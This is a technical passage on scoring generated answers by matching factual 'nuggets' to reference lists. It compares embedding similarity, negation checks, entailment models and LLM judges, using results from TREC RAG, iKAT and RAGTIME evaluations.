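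An older result may have the same explanation. *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (Blagec, Xu and colleagues, 2019) compared 11 pairs of biomedical sentences that experts had rated as highly similar with 13 negated pairs and 7 pairs containing opposites. In all six models tested, the contradictory pairs had higher average cosines than the similar pairs. For the sent2vec model, the averages were 0.706 for the similar pairs, 0.967 for the negated pairs and 0.983 for the opposites. Frias suggests that the contradictory pairs shared more words.

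This defence matters for choosing an encoder, since some do separate opposites when the wording is comparable. It matters less for scoring, because true and false facts in real answers don't share equal numbers of words with the reference. If people tend to reverse a fact by changing one word and restate it by changing most of them, the test with unequal overlap is closer to what a matcher has to handle.

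Nugget matching probably falls between the two tests. A system that has never seen the reference nuggets doesn't make its errors by editing them, so its wrong nuggets may share fewer words with them than Frias's reversals share with their originals. But many facts have a standard wording that both a person and a model would use, which is how a pair like A2 and R2 can arise.

### Evidence from document search

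Much larger tests exist for retrieval, where software ranks documents for a query. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) built CoverageBench-Negate from six collections, including the TREC RAG track of 2024 and the RAGTIME track. A language model wrote a contradictory version of each nugget, then edited documents that supported the original so that they supported the contradictory one. For example, a sentence saying that a child's white blood cell count will return to normal was changed to say that it often remains elevated. This produced 63,372 pairs of documents.

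The researchers counted how often each search method scored the original document higher than the edited one. BM25 ranks documents by the query words they contain, and the two dense retrievers, Qwen3 and Jina, rank them by embedding similarity.

| Pairs | BM25 | Qwen3 | Jina |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 68.8% | 56.0% | 52.2% |
| Edits of less than 2% of the document | 83.9% | 58.1% | 56.3% |

The dense retrievers' scores hardly changed when a document was edited to contradict the original. BM25 doesn't recognize contradictions either, so it probably ranked originals higher because some edits removed words that were in the query. Ranking the original higher isn't necessarily correct, since the query may not indicate which version is true. The percentages also come from somewhat different sets of pairs, because a pair counted for a method only if that method ranked both documents in its top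 1,000.

This test measures retrieval, which differs from nugget matching because the retrievers compare a query with a whole document, where the changed claim may be one sentence among many, while a nugget matcher compares two short sentences. The pairs are also imperfect. Two people checked 120 of them, and one found a real contradiction in 90% while the other found one in 78%.

In *Negation is Not Semantic*, Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026) looked for biomedical abstracts that contradict a claim. They used 64 claims and measured mean reciprocal rank. Each claim scores 1 if the first correct abstract is ranked first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on, and the scores are then averaged.

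| Search method | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|
| Embeddings, with 25 negatively worded queries per claim | 0.023 |
| BM25 | 0.109 |
| BM25 with a negation filter | 0.750 |
| Embeddings with a negation filter | 0.766 |

The filter keeps only sentences that contain one of 23 negation phrases common in clinical writing. With this filter, embeddings and BM25 did about equally well, so checking for negation seems to matter more than the choice of search method. However, the variants also differ in how many documents they retrieve and how they rank them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the negation check. Sahoo and colleagues partly attribute the 0.023 result to the ranking formula.

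This success did not carry over to TREC's much larger collection of abstracts. There, the BM25 version with the filter had an F1 of only 8.57 out of 100 for finding contradictions, though this was still the second-best result of any team. A filter for negation phrases would also miss A2, which reverses R2 without using one.

### Running reversed nuggets through the matcher

An evaluator can measure false matches directly by giving the matcher facts that are known to be wrong. Frias recommends two kinds of test pair: those that share wording but differ in meaning, and those that share meaning but not wording. None of the four software test suites in the audit included a pair of the first kind. For nuggets, the test could go as follows:

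1. Choose about 50 reference nuggets from different questions. For each, write the four variants in the table for R2, and make sure the opposites cover all the kinds of change that matter for the subject.
2. Add true nuggets about the same topics that are not on the reference list. These test for matches between different facts.
3. Ask someone who didn't build the matcher to write part of the set. The combined formula in Frias's audit would have looked successful if it had been tested on only one set of texts.
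4. Have people check that each opposite really conflicts with its original. For CoverageBench-Negate, two language models agreed only about 53% of the time on whether a nugget and its negation could both be true.
5. Run the matcher with the final encoder and θ. Report the share of wrong variants it accepts and the share of correct paraphrases it accepts, separately for each kind of change and for close and distant wording.
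6. Score a complete answer that consists only of reversed nuggets. Its precision and recall should both be zero. If the matcher accepts four of five reversed leaf nuggets, the answer gets an F1 of 0.8 without containing one correct fact.

The negated nuggets in CoverageBench-Negate can supply some of the opposites. Abrishamchian and colleagues released them with labels for six types of negation, such as quantitative inversion and directional reversal, and with the cosine similarity between each nugget and its negation. The dataset doesn't include paraphrases, so an evaluator still has to write those.

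If the matcher accepts none of 50 reversed nuggets, its true error rate could still be about 6%. Five examples of one kind of change can reveal a serious weakness, but they are too few to rule one out.

### Comparing numbers, names and negations separately

Software can also check details that embeddings handle poorly. For every pair that reaches θ, it can compare:

- **Numbers and dates**, after converting units and allowing for rounding. This separates two weeks from two months.
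- **Names and technical terms**, with a list of synonyms. This separates anthocyanins from carotenoids.
- **Negations and opposites**, such as "not", "without", "longer" and "shorter". The list can also include words that change the strength of a claim, such as "may", "always" and "causes".

A pair of facts that differ in names, numbers or negation should go to a person or a second model instead of being rejected automatically. "Oak leaves do not fall before spring" and "Oak leaves stay on all winter" state nearly the same fact, but only one contains a negation. Checking for these differences also misses some false matches. "The snake bites the tiger" and "The tiger bites the snake" have the same names and no numbers or negations, so catching that error requires a method that processes both sentences together, such as an entailment model.

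Koneru and colleagues use separate checks for statistical findings because embeddings may not reflect differences in numbers. GPT-4 sorts each finding into five fields: the variables, the direction of the effect, the confidence intervals, the type of test and the sample size. A fixed formula then counts the fields that agree.

One of their examples shows that the choice of fields matters. In both findings, people mention the mental states of outsiders less often than those of their own group. The shares are 9.7% for outsiders and 27.6% for their own group in the correct finding, but 0.5% and 3.6% in the extracted one, because the extracted finding concerns a different kind of mental state. It still gets partial credit for the variables and the direction, and full credit for the test and sample size. None of the five fields holds the percentages, which are the clearest sign that the results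 differ.

The software has to apply these checks before it chooses the matches, and rejecting one pair may not be enough. If it rejects A2 with R2 in the leaf example, the greedy rule matches A2 with R1 instead, at 0.72. The number of matches stays at three, so the scores don't change. It is safer to exclude an answer nugget from all matches if it contradicts any reference nugget. The leaf answer then has only two matches and an F1 of 0.364, below the 0.545 that a reader would give it, because the matcher still fails to pair A1 with R1.

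## Facts wrongly missed

With θ at 0.7, the matcher misses the pair A1 and R1, whose similarity is 0.55. A missed match makes an answer appear to omit a required fact and add an unnecessary one.

### Why two statements of one fact can score low

A1 replaces "chlorophyll" with "the green pigment", "breaks down" with "disappears" and "autumn" with "the fall". An encoder may handle each change well on its own but still give the pair a low similarity, because together the changes leave almost no shared words. Full rewrites that keep the meaning often share this few words with the original, as in the texts Frias tested.

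A single specialist term can also cause a miss. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025), a study of models that extract data from medical reports, gives cosine similarities for selected pairs of terms. The table shows some of these similarities for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and for an encoder trained on medical texts.

| Pair | MiniLM | Medical encoder |
|---|---|---|
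| Liver metastases / metastatic lesion in liver | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Heart attack / myocardial infarction | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| CHF / congestive heart failure | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| RCC / renal cell carcinoma | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| Bladder / head-and-neck | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| No evidence of tumour / evidence of tumour | 0.80 | 0.96 |

With θ at 0.7, MiniLM misses "heart attack" and both abbreviations but accepts the contradiction in the last row. The medical encoder accepts every pair. It scores "bladder" and "head and neck" as more similar than either abbreviation and its full form, so no threshold would accept the abbreviations and reject the unrelated body parts. These terms are compared on their own, and in full nuggets the surrounding words would make the differences smaller.

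Other medical encoders do badly even on common synonyms. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tests whether language models change a diagnosis when a patient objects, so its software has to decide whether two names mean the same disease. BioBERT, an encoder trained on biomedical texts, gave "influenza" and "flu" a cosine similarity of 0.447, but gave carpal tunnel syndrome and cubital tunnel syndrome, which are different conditions, 0.807. The researchers compared each of four pairs of synonyms with each of six pairs of related but different diseases. BioBERT scored the synonyms as more similar in only 8 of the 24 comparisons, while encoders trained on the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) did so in 21 or 22. An encoder trained on few texts about drugs may also fail to place a trade name such as "Tylenol" near "paracetamol".

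The scorer can miss a correct fact whose number is in a different unit or format from the reference. An encoder doesn't convert 305 feet into 93 metres. Deng and colleagues found that encoders struggle with decimals, large integers and numbers with commas, such as 3,035, because they often split such numbers into several pieces. Format doesn't always matter, though. MiniLM gives "Stage II cancer" and "Stage 2 cancer" a similarity of 0.95. A separate number check, added to prevent false matches, can also miss correct facts if it compares 305 with 93 without converting the units.

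Splitting can also leave a pronoun where the subject should be. *FactReasoner* (2025), a method for assessing the factuality of long answers, prevents this by requiring nouns in its splitting instructions. The instructions also require keeping the original wording where possible. This lowers the risk of changing a fact, but it leaves phrases like "the green pigment" unchanged, so the matcher still has to match the paraphrase to the reference fact.

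Sometimes the reference fact follows from the answer only by a short inference. "Carotenoids are in the leaf from spring until it falls" implies R5, that they are present all summer, without mentioning summer. The inference may also need two nuggets. An answer might state that Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1903 and that she won another in 1911. Together these imply the reference nugget "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes", but a matcher that compares one pair at a time can't combine them.

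Finally, the two lists may store facts in different forms, as with the runx2 nuggets, which people wrote as predicates and models wrote as sentences. Unlike paraphrase, which affects some pairs more than others, this difference affects every pair. Bartles and colleagues chose their threshold on lists that differ in this way, so the threshold may already partly allow for the difference. An evaluator who rewrites both lists as sentences should therefore set θ again.

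### Measured rates of missed rewordings

The best measurements are for medical terms. In *Generalist embedding models are better at short-context clinical semantic search* (2024), Excoffier, Roehr and colleagues took 100 diagnoses from ICD-10-CM, the coding system US hospitals use for billing, and had ChatGPT reword each description ten times. An encoder then had to find the original of each of the 1,000 rewordings among the descriptions of all the codes.

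| Encoder | Right code | Right category |
|---|---|---|
| jina-embeddings-v2-base-en, the best of 19 | 84.0% | 92.8% |
| S-PubMedBERT | 78.1% | 91.8% |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 76.2% | 91.0% |
| ClinicalBERT, the best clinical encoder | 64.4% | 82.6% |
| PubMedBERT | 48.9% | 76.0% |

MiniLM missed almost a quarter of the rewordings, though in more than half of those cases it chose a code in the right category. S-PubMedBERT is PubMedBERT trained further on general texts to compare sentences, which raised its result by 29 percentage points. All six encoders in the published examples chose a wrong code for "pregnancy in the wrong place", a rewording of "ectopic pregnancy".

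The test is easier than nugget matching in two ways. Many of the rewordings only rearrange the original, such as "Shoulder and upper arm traumatic amputation", and are easier to match than A1 and R1. The test also has no threshold, so an encoder can get credit for a correct pair that θ would reject. But the test is harder in another way, because a national coding system has far more wrong candidates than a reference list of 12 or 20 nuggets.

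Accuracy can vary widely even within medicine. For *ArcMAP*, a tool that maps terms in British health records to standard ones, the best encoder's first choice was right for 92.9% of medication names but only 37.0% of laboratory test names. An average over both would hide the poor result for laboratory tests.

*FactNet* (2026) links facts in the database Wikidata to Wikipedia text. For 500 facts for which the software had found no text, people searched the full page themselves. Among the facts that the software had wrongly missed, the main cause was paraphrase in 46% of cases, text outside the searched sections in 29%, and missing alternative names in 19%. The software used strict rules. Embeddings should cope better with paraphrase, so the shares would probably differ for an embedding matcher.

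### Worked cases of unequal grain

A matcher can also miss facts because one list packs several of them into a single nugget. Suppose that a reference list has one nugget, "Flu causes fever, cough and muscle aches", and that the answer has three:

- Flu causes fever.
- Flu causes a cough.
- Flu causes muscle aches.

If all three also have a similarity of at least θ to the reference nugget, one-to-one matching accepts only one of them, so precision is 1/3, recall is 1/1 and F1 is 0.5. Free matching accepts all three, so every score is 1. If the evaluator instead splits the reference into the same three facts and the matcher pairs each symptom correctly, every score is 1 under both rules.

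Free matching seems to solve the problem, but it can't detect an incomplete answer. The table adds an answer that mentions only fever.

| Answer | Reference | Matching | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three symptoms | One nugget | One-to-one | 1/3 | 1/1 | 0.5 |
| All three symptoms | One nugget | Free | 3/3 | 1/1 | 1 |
| All three symptoms | Three nuggets | Either | 3/3 | 3/3 | 1 |
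| Fever only | One nugget | Either | 1/1 | 1/1 | 1 |
| Fever only | Three nuggets | Either | 1/1 | 1/3 | 0.5 |

With a single reference nugget and one-to-one matching, the answer that mentions only fever scores higher than the complete one. Splitting the reference nugget gives the complete answer the higher score.

In the reverse case, the answer has one nugget that lists all three symptoms, and the reference list has a separate nugget for each. One-to-one matching gives a precision of 1/1, a recall of 1/3 and an F1 of 0.5. Free matching or splitting the answer nugget gives 1 for all three scores. The one-to-one F1 is the same as in the first case, but the low score is now recall, so a developer might add symptoms that the answer already includes.

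All these results assume that each pair's similarity reaches the threshold θ. A short nugget about fever covers only part of the longer one, so their similarity may fall below θ, and then even free matching finds no match.

The error lowers the score less when the lists are longer. If both lists also contain four other facts that match correctly, one-to-one matching finds five matches between five nuggets on one list and seven on the other. F1 is then 10/12, or 0.83, for an answer that covers everything. Schmidt and colleagues found that people and models often disagree about how finely to split facts, so an evaluator should expect some of these losses even under a shared guideline.

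Li and colleagues offer another solution, which is to write each nugget as a question with its answers. The nugget "Which symptoms does flu cause?" can list all three symptoms and require either one or all of them. Credit is all or nothing, so an answer that mentions only fever gets full credit if one symptom is required and none if all are. Three separate nuggets would give it one third of the credit.

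### How writing style affects the scores

A missed match lowers precision, recall and F1 by as much as a false match raises them. A true fact in the generated answer that is missing from the reference list lowers precision but not recall.

When the program misses a match, an answer can also score higher by repeating the fact in different words. Suppose a developer adds "Chlorophyll breaks down in autumn" to the leaf answer and keeps A1. With θ at 0.7, the program now finds four matches between five reference nuggets and seven answer nuggets. F1 rises from 0.545 to 0.667, although the added sentence only repeats a fact already in the answer.

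Whether missed matches affect the ranking depends on how evenly they fall. Let $t_X$ be the share of system X's true matches that the matcher finds, and $F_X$ the F1 it would have if the matcher found them all. If there are no false matches and this share is the same for every question, X's measured F1 is $t_XF_X$, because only the number of matches changes. When $t$ is equal for all systems, every score shrinks by the same proportion and the order stays the same, apart from chance. X wrongly falls below Y when

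$$F_X>F_Y\quad\text{but}\quad t_XF_X<t_YF_Y$$

Suppose system X should score 0.80 and system Y 0.70, but the matcher finds only 75% of X's true matches and 90% of Y's because X's writing differs more from the reference. X then scores 0.60 and Y scores 0.63, so X ranks lower. Using the same matcher for every system doesn't prevent this, because the matcher can suit one system's style better than another's.

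Pourpre's low score for the librarian's run at TREC 2005 is a real example. Marton and Radul warned that automatic scoring tends to undervalue new results for this reason. *The Patient Is Always Right?* measured how much this error can differ between models. Comparing diagnosis names outside UMLS as plain text, which treats a rewording as a different diagnosis, would have raised GPT-5.6 Luna's rate of changed diagnoses by 22.2 percentage points on one dataset and 4.5 on the other. For the other eight models, the rate would have moved by at most 2.6 points on either dataset. The gap between models would probably be smaller with embeddings, which recognize many rewordings that text matching misses.

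The results of Bartles and colleagues suggest that style also matters with embeddings. When the 17 models wrote nuggets from the reference answers, adding a worked example raised Mistral Small's F1 from 41.0% to 67.4% and its rank from 15th to 7th. Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 56.1% to 72.6%, and from 9th to 3rd, while Falcon 3 (7B) fell from 54.4% to 44.8%. An example can help a model find more facts, but it also shows how finely people divided the facts and how they worded them, so some of the gains may come from imitating their style.

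An evaluator can estimate $t$ by having people mark true pairs for each system and calculating the share that reach θ. With 50 pairs per system and a rate of 80%, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so the sample can reveal a large difference in style but not a small one.

### Remedies and their costs

Besides lowering θ, an evaluator can use remedies that address particular causes.

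**Each reference nugget can have several phrasings.** The matcher compares the answer nugget with each phrasing and keeps the highest similarity. *Mapping and Harmonization of CVX vaccine terms to the Vaccine Ontology* did this for vaccine names, after replacing common abbreviations and trade names with full terms. A language model can supply the phrasings. *CoLa-ICD* (2026), a system for assigning diagnosis codes, uses one to write abbreviations, everyday expressions and longer definitions for each diagnosis. Its instructions exclude highly ambiguous abbreviations and any cause or stage that the original diagnosis doesn't imply.

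Extra phrasings take little computing, because the evaluator can store their embeddings, but each one is another chance for a false match. If a wrong nugget has a 2% chance of reaching θ with any one phrasing, five phrasings raise the chance to as much as 10%. The evaluator therefore has to set θ again, using the highest similarity across the phrasings.

Each phrasing should contain only the fact in question. Marton and Radul tried using whole responses that assessors had already accepted, which took far more resources and gave no clear improvement. One accepted sentence mentioned that the composer Aaron Copland was born in Brooklyn, but also praised American classical music. A copy cut off before the word "Brooklyn" got credit for his birthplace because it shared the rest of the wording.

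A scorer can put both lists of facts in the same form before comparing them. *FactSim* (2026), a method for checking summaries of opinions, uses GPT-4 to turn both texts into short tuples before computing embeddings. In its examples, matching pairs consistently scored higher than non-matching ones, while word-overlap scores were unstable when a sentence changed in wording or meaning. The conversion takes extra model calls and can lose details, especially because *FactSim* reduces each description to one word, so "may cause" and "causes" could end up the same. The model should convert the answer without seeing the reference list, or it may change the answer's facts to fit.

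Software can first look up names as standard concepts and use embeddings only for the rest. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, UMLS lookup was enough for 71% to 92% of the comparisons between first and final diagnoses on one dataset, depending on the model. On the other dataset, where the names were more specific, it was enough for 31% to 80%. The lookup can also link a name to a broader concept, so the researchers accepted only links with a confidence above 0.85.

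**The question as context.** Putting the question in front of every nugget can restore a missing subject, but it also makes all nuggets look more alike. As a simplified case, suppose that adding the question adds the same vector $q$ to two nugget embeddings $u$ and $v$. All three have length 1, and $q$ is at right angles to the other two. If the original cosine is $s$, the new one is

$$\frac{(u+q)\cdot(v+q)}{\lVert u+q\rVert\,\lVert v+q\rVert}=\frac{1+s}{2}$$

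The similarity between A1 and R1 would rise from 0.55 to 0.775, but an unrelated pair's would rise from 0.45 to 0.725 and also pass a threshold of 0.7. The ranking of the pairs doesn't change, so the added text helps only if it makes a nugget's meaning clearer. Giving the question to the splitter instead avoids adding the same words to every nugget.

Comparing each reference nugget with the answer's original sentences avoids errors from splitting, and using two neighbouring sentences together can supply a missing subject or the second half of an inference. But one embedding then has to represent several facts, which may lower its similarity to any single reference nugget. For example, the first sentence of the leaf answer combines the correct A1 with the false A2. Embedding the whole answer mixes even more facts. The evaluator also still needs the answer nuggets to compute nugget precision.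 Longer passages are more useful with a matcher that processes the reference nugget and the passage together, because it doesn't have to compress the passage into one embedding first.

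## Using entailment models and language models as matchers

An encoder computes the embedding of each nugget separately, so it never compares the words of two nuggets directly. Entailment models and large language models (LLMs) process both texts at once and can compare "longer days" in one with "shorter days" in the other. They can also determine whether an answer states a particular fact, which is more useful than knowing how similar two texts are. They are slower because they need a separate pass for every comparison.

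### How each matcher decides

An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and assigns a probability to each of three labels: the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. The model learns these labels from pairs of texts that people have labeled. For nugget matching, the answer nugget is the premise and the reference nugget is the hypothesis. The pair matches if "follows" is the most probable label.

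An LLM judge usually gets the whole answer. For the iKAT 2024 track on conversational search, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues gave GPT-4o one reference nugget and the full answer and had it reply yes or no to the question "Does the Response capture the Gold Information?" A judge can also label several nuggets in one call. AutoNuggetizer, the framework from TREC's 2024 RAG track, sends up to ten.

| Matcher | Texts in one call | Calls for 12 reference and 12 answer nuggets | Scores |
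|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | One answer nugget, one reference nugget | 144 | Precision and recall |
| LLM judge, single nugget | Whole answer, one reference nugget | 12 | Recall |
| LLM judge, list | Whole answer, up to ten reference nuggets | 2 | Recall |

Judging the whole answer avoids errors from splitting it and lets the judge combine facts from different sentences. But it measures only recall, because nugget precision requires splitting the answer and checking each answer nugget against the reference list.

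In the leaf example, a good judge would give a yes for R1, R3 and R4 and a no for R2 and R5, as a reader would. The answer contradicts R2 but only omits R5, and a no doesn't distinguish between the two. An entailment model has a separate label for contradiction, which could flag A2. It may have more trouble matching A1 to R1, which requires the knowledge that the green pigment is chlorophyll.

### A question with a direction

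Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the order of the two nuggets, but implication does. R3 states that carotenoids make leaves yellow and orange. Suppose one answer nugget states that they make leaves yellow, orange and brown, and another mentions only yellow. The first implies R3, and R3 implies the second. An encoder could give both the same similarity to R3, although only the first states the whole fact.

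For recall, the natural check is whether the answer implies the reference nugget. The direction is less obvious for precision. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues count an answer nugget as correct if it implies at least one reference nugget. This rule accepts the nugget with "brown", even though brown isn't on the list, and rejects the nugget with only "yellow", even though R3 fully supports it. RAGChecker defines precision by whether the reference supports each claim in the answer, which reverses both results. Requiring implication in both directions comes closest to testing whether two nuggets state the same fact, but it rejects both the "brown" and the "yellow" nugget.

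A judge with a reference nugget only has to decide whether the answer states the fact, not whether the fact is true. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured how much a reference helps. They had a small language model solve hard mathematics problems and used rule-based software to determine which answers were right. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, DeepSeek v3's agreement with the software was 0.72 when it judged the answers without a reference and 0.98 when it was given the correct answer. A model with 1.7 billion parameters, about 1/400 the size of DeepSeek v3, reached 0.97 when given the correct answer. However, these were short answers with one correct value, and judges agree with people less well on nuggets.

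### The iKAT 2024 matching experiments

Abbasiantaeb and colleagues tested GPT-4o and a far smaller entailment model from the DeBERTa family as matchers on whole answers. They took answers to 25 conversation turns from one run per team and paired them with reference nuggets, which gave 1,356 pairs. Three crowd workers judged whether the answer in each pair covered the nugget, and the majority decided the label. The researchers threw out the work of anyone who failed a hidden test question.

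| Matcher | Same decision as the majority | Cohen's κ | τ between system rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90% | 0.61 | 0.867 |
| DeBERTa | 80.5% | 0.247 | 0.6 |

DeBERTa's 80.5% sounds respectable until one allows for chance. Most answers cover few of the nuggets, so a matcher that often says no will often be right. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each side kept its own share of yeses and noes but assigned them at random. For example, if both sides say no 85% of the time, $p_e$ is $0.85^2+0.15^2$, or about 0.745. The published figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.74 for both matchers. DeBERTa's agreement is therefore a quarter of the way from chance to perfect, and GPT-4o's is about three fifths of the way.

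The system rankings look better than the individual decisions, partly because errors on single nuggets average out. But the correlations are consistent with a ranking of only six systems, or 15 pairs. If there were six, GPT-4o reversed one pair and DeBERTa three, and each reversal changes τ by 0.13.

None of the matchers in this test used embeddings, so the test can't show whether either one is better than cosine similarity with a threshold. It is also weak evidence against entailment models in general, because it included only one, which was run on whole answers instead of the short pairs that suit such models best. But the one entailment model in Frias's audit did no better than the encoders, even on short pairs.

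### Pairs of nuggets or the whole answer

Abbasiantaeb and colleagues calculated recall for the main scores in two ways. In the first, DeBERTa compared every nugget from an answer with every reference nugget. In the second, a matcher checked each reference nugget against the whole answer. For a run called uva-3, recall was 0.138 with the first method and 0.368 with the second.

The gap can't be attributed to splitting alone, because GPT-4o judged the whole answers and a different model probably matched the nuggets. Splitting could still contribute, since GPT-4o had copied the nuggets word for word from the answers. Some may contain pronouns without the nouns they refer to, and a single nugget may hold only half of a reference fact.

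The length of the reference nuggets seems to matter less than one might expect, given that a short answer nugget seldom implies a long reference nugget. The nuggets that GPT-4o copied from the passages are on average less than half as long as those the assessors copied, but uva-3's recall shows much the same gap when GPT-4o's nuggets are the reference (0.120 with pairs and 0.379 with whole answers).

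Across all the runs, the two ways of measuring recall ranked systems similarly (τ = 0.778). An evaluator can therefore use either to compare systems, within limits, but should explain how the matcher worked when reporting that an answer covers 14% or 37% of the facts.

### AutoNuggetizer

In AutoNuggetizer, Pradeep and colleagues gave GPT-4o the question, the answer and up to ten nuggets per call. GPT-4o labeled each nugget as fully supported, partially supported or not supported by the answer. In one example, an answer about African rulers who supplied slaves to European traders was labeled as partially supporting the nugget "African rulers exchanged slaves for firearms". The main score is the share of vital nuggets with full support, so partial support does not raise it.

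NIST's assessors assigned the same three labels by hand to answers from 45 runs on 56 questions. They had edited GPT-4o's draft lists for 36 of the questions and written their own for the other 20. The assessor who prepared each list also matched answers to it, without seeing GPT-4o's labels.

When GPT-4o both wrote the lists and did the matching, its ranking of the systems correlated with the assessors' at τ = 0.887 on the questions with edited lists and 0.727 on those with lists written from scratch. Part of that difference comes from the smaller number of questions with lists written from scratch, since a subset of 20 questions with edited lists gave 0.826. The edited lists also started from GPT-4o's drafts, which may have made the two methods look more alike.

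Agreement on single questions was much lower. When Pradeep and colleagues ranked the systems separately for each question, the correlations for the fully automatic version averaged 0.490 on the questions whose lists assessors had edited. The average rose to 0.662 when GPT-4o did only the matching and used the edited lists. Having people check the lists therefore helps, but a developer still can't rely on the score for any one answer. Pradeep and colleagues call the fully automatic version inadequate for debugging individual answers.

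The labels show where GPT-4o and the assessors differed. These are the shares for the 36 questions with edited lists:

| | Full support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors | 35.6% | 6.6% | 57.9% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 18.7% | 54.1% |

GPT-4o differed from the assessors mainly in using the partial support label almost three times as often. It gave both full support and no support less often, so it was not simply stricter. If partial support earned half a point, the average score would be 38.9% from the assessors and 36.6% from GPT-4o, instead of 35.6% and 27.2%. An evaluator can therefore narrow the gap by changing the scoring rule rather than the judge.

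GPT-4o and the assessors both gave full support in 23.8% of all cases. If every other label counts as a no, these percentages imply that they made the same decision about 85% of the time, with a κ of about 0.65. This κ is close to GPT-4o's 0.61 in the iKAT test, even though the prompts, questions and human judges were different.

### Matching at TREC in 2025

Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) report in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* that the track kept this method but changed the models. Four language models proposed nuggets, which GPT-4.1 merged and later matched to the answers. The questions were also longer. One asked about sport's effect on society and mentioned athletes' pay, inclusion, business, equipment and training.

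The organizers compared three levels of human work on 22 questions. In the first, models did every step, starting with creating the nuggets. In the second, assessors edited the nuggets and GPT-4.1 matched them. In the third, assessors edited and matched the nuggets.

The second and third levels use the same nuggets, so comparing them isolates the effect of the matching. For the 20 runs that assessors matched by hand, the two levels' published scores rank 14 of the 190 pairs of runs in opposite orders and leave five tied, which gives a τ of about 0.84. The top two runs swap places, as assessors gave Kun-Third 0.39 and LAS-agentic-RAG-agent 0.37, while GPT-4.1 gave them 0.48 and 0.50.

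The track also reported how many parts of each question an answer covered. A part counts as covered if at least one of its nuggets has full support, so one wrong label can decide whether the answer gets credit for a part such as athletes' pay.

In RAGTIME, human assessors matched nuggets in reports of up to 2,000 characters, going through 24,399 sentences. Human matching would have cost too much for reports of up to 10,000 characters, so a program called Auto-ARGUE matched the nuggets in those reports using the model Llama 3 70B. People wrote the nuggets for both lengths.

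Lawrie and colleagues also ran Auto-ARGUE on the short reports to compare it with the assessors. Its ranking by nugget coverage correlated with theirs at only τ = 0.549. Auto-ARGUE gave one team's two runs coverage scores of 0.478 and 0.393, but the assessors gave them 0.124 and 0.218, reversing their order. The disagreement could come from judging citations as well as from matching, because RAGTIME counts a nugget only if the citations support the sentence that states it, and the assessors found far fewer supported sentences in the first run than in the second.

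Even the scores for the short reports were partly automatic, because an assignment error left 7,961 of 25,032 citation judgements undone and GPT-5 mini filled them in. Its precision and recall were both about 0.81 on a balanced sample that people had judged. Counting all the unjudged citations as unsupported barely changed the ranking by coverage (τ = 0.998), while counting them all as supported changed it more (τ = 0.818).

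### A newer judge against similarity alone

GPT-4o and Llama 3 date from 2024, and newer judges may do better. In 2026, Mun and colleagues had GPT-5.2 decide whether two comments on a research paper make the same point. It judged only pairs whose cosine similarity reached a cut-off, which they had set from match rates in a labelled sample. GPT-5.2's F1 against the majority decision of three people was 0.867 for pairs of human comments and 0.906 for pairs of one human comment and one model comment.

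The second figure is less reliable than it looks. The table shows the counts behind it, calculated from the published percentages. Each similarity band has 20 labelled pairs.

| Similarity | Share of all pairs judged | True matches | Found by GPT-5.2 | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 75.3% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.55 to 0.65 | 21.0% | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.65 and above | 3.8% | 13 | 11 | 1 |

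Mun and colleagues calculated F1 within each band and then averaged the three values, weighting each by its band's share. The lowest band gets three quarters of the weight, and its perfect F1 is based on just two true matches. Weighting the counts before calculating F1 gives a precision of about 0.86, a recall of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.80. For pairs of human comments, the order of calculation makes almost no difference.

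Even 0.80 is far better than the score for similarity alone on the same pairs. Accepting every pair with a similarity of at least 0.55, without a judge, gives an F1 of about 0.50, and cut-offs of 0.45 and 0.65 do worse. The sample is small, and review comments are longer than nuggets, but this test directly compares an embedding matcher with a judge, which the iKAT test didn't do.

The people who judged these pairs agreed only moderately with each other (0.64 to 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A different group might therefore have given the same answers as GPT-5.2 on some of the pairs counted as its errors.

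### Strict in one track, lenient in another

A judge can score answers too high or too low. The table compares people's scores with judges' scores on the same answers and nuggets.

| Track and judge | What the score covers | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG 2024, GPT-4o | Full support, all nuggets | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| RAG 2025, GPT-4.1 | Full support, vital nuggets, average of 20 runs | 0.25 | 0.34 |
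| RAGTIME 2025, Llama 3 70B | Nugget coverage of the run with the best human F1 | 0.227 | 0.498 |

In 2025, GPT-4.1 scored all 20 runs higher than the assessors did. The questions had also changed, and the assessors may have been stricter, so this doesn't show that GPT-4.1 is more lenient than GPT-4o. Still, an evaluator can't assume that last year's correction will suit this year's judge. Pradeep and colleagues similarly warn that a different prompt or model might change their results, and they didn't test any alternatives.

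The prompt defines what counts as a match, as θ does in an embedding matcher. AutoNuggetizer's prompt requires the answer to capture the whole nugget. Mun and colleagues' prompt counts two comments as a match if they share one concrete point, even if one also makes other points, but not if they merely concern the same topic. An answer that mentions only yellow could therefore match R3 under the second prompt but not the first. Scores are comparable only between judges that use the same model and prompt, and even then repeated runs can differ, as Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran found when their judge scored the same answers five times.

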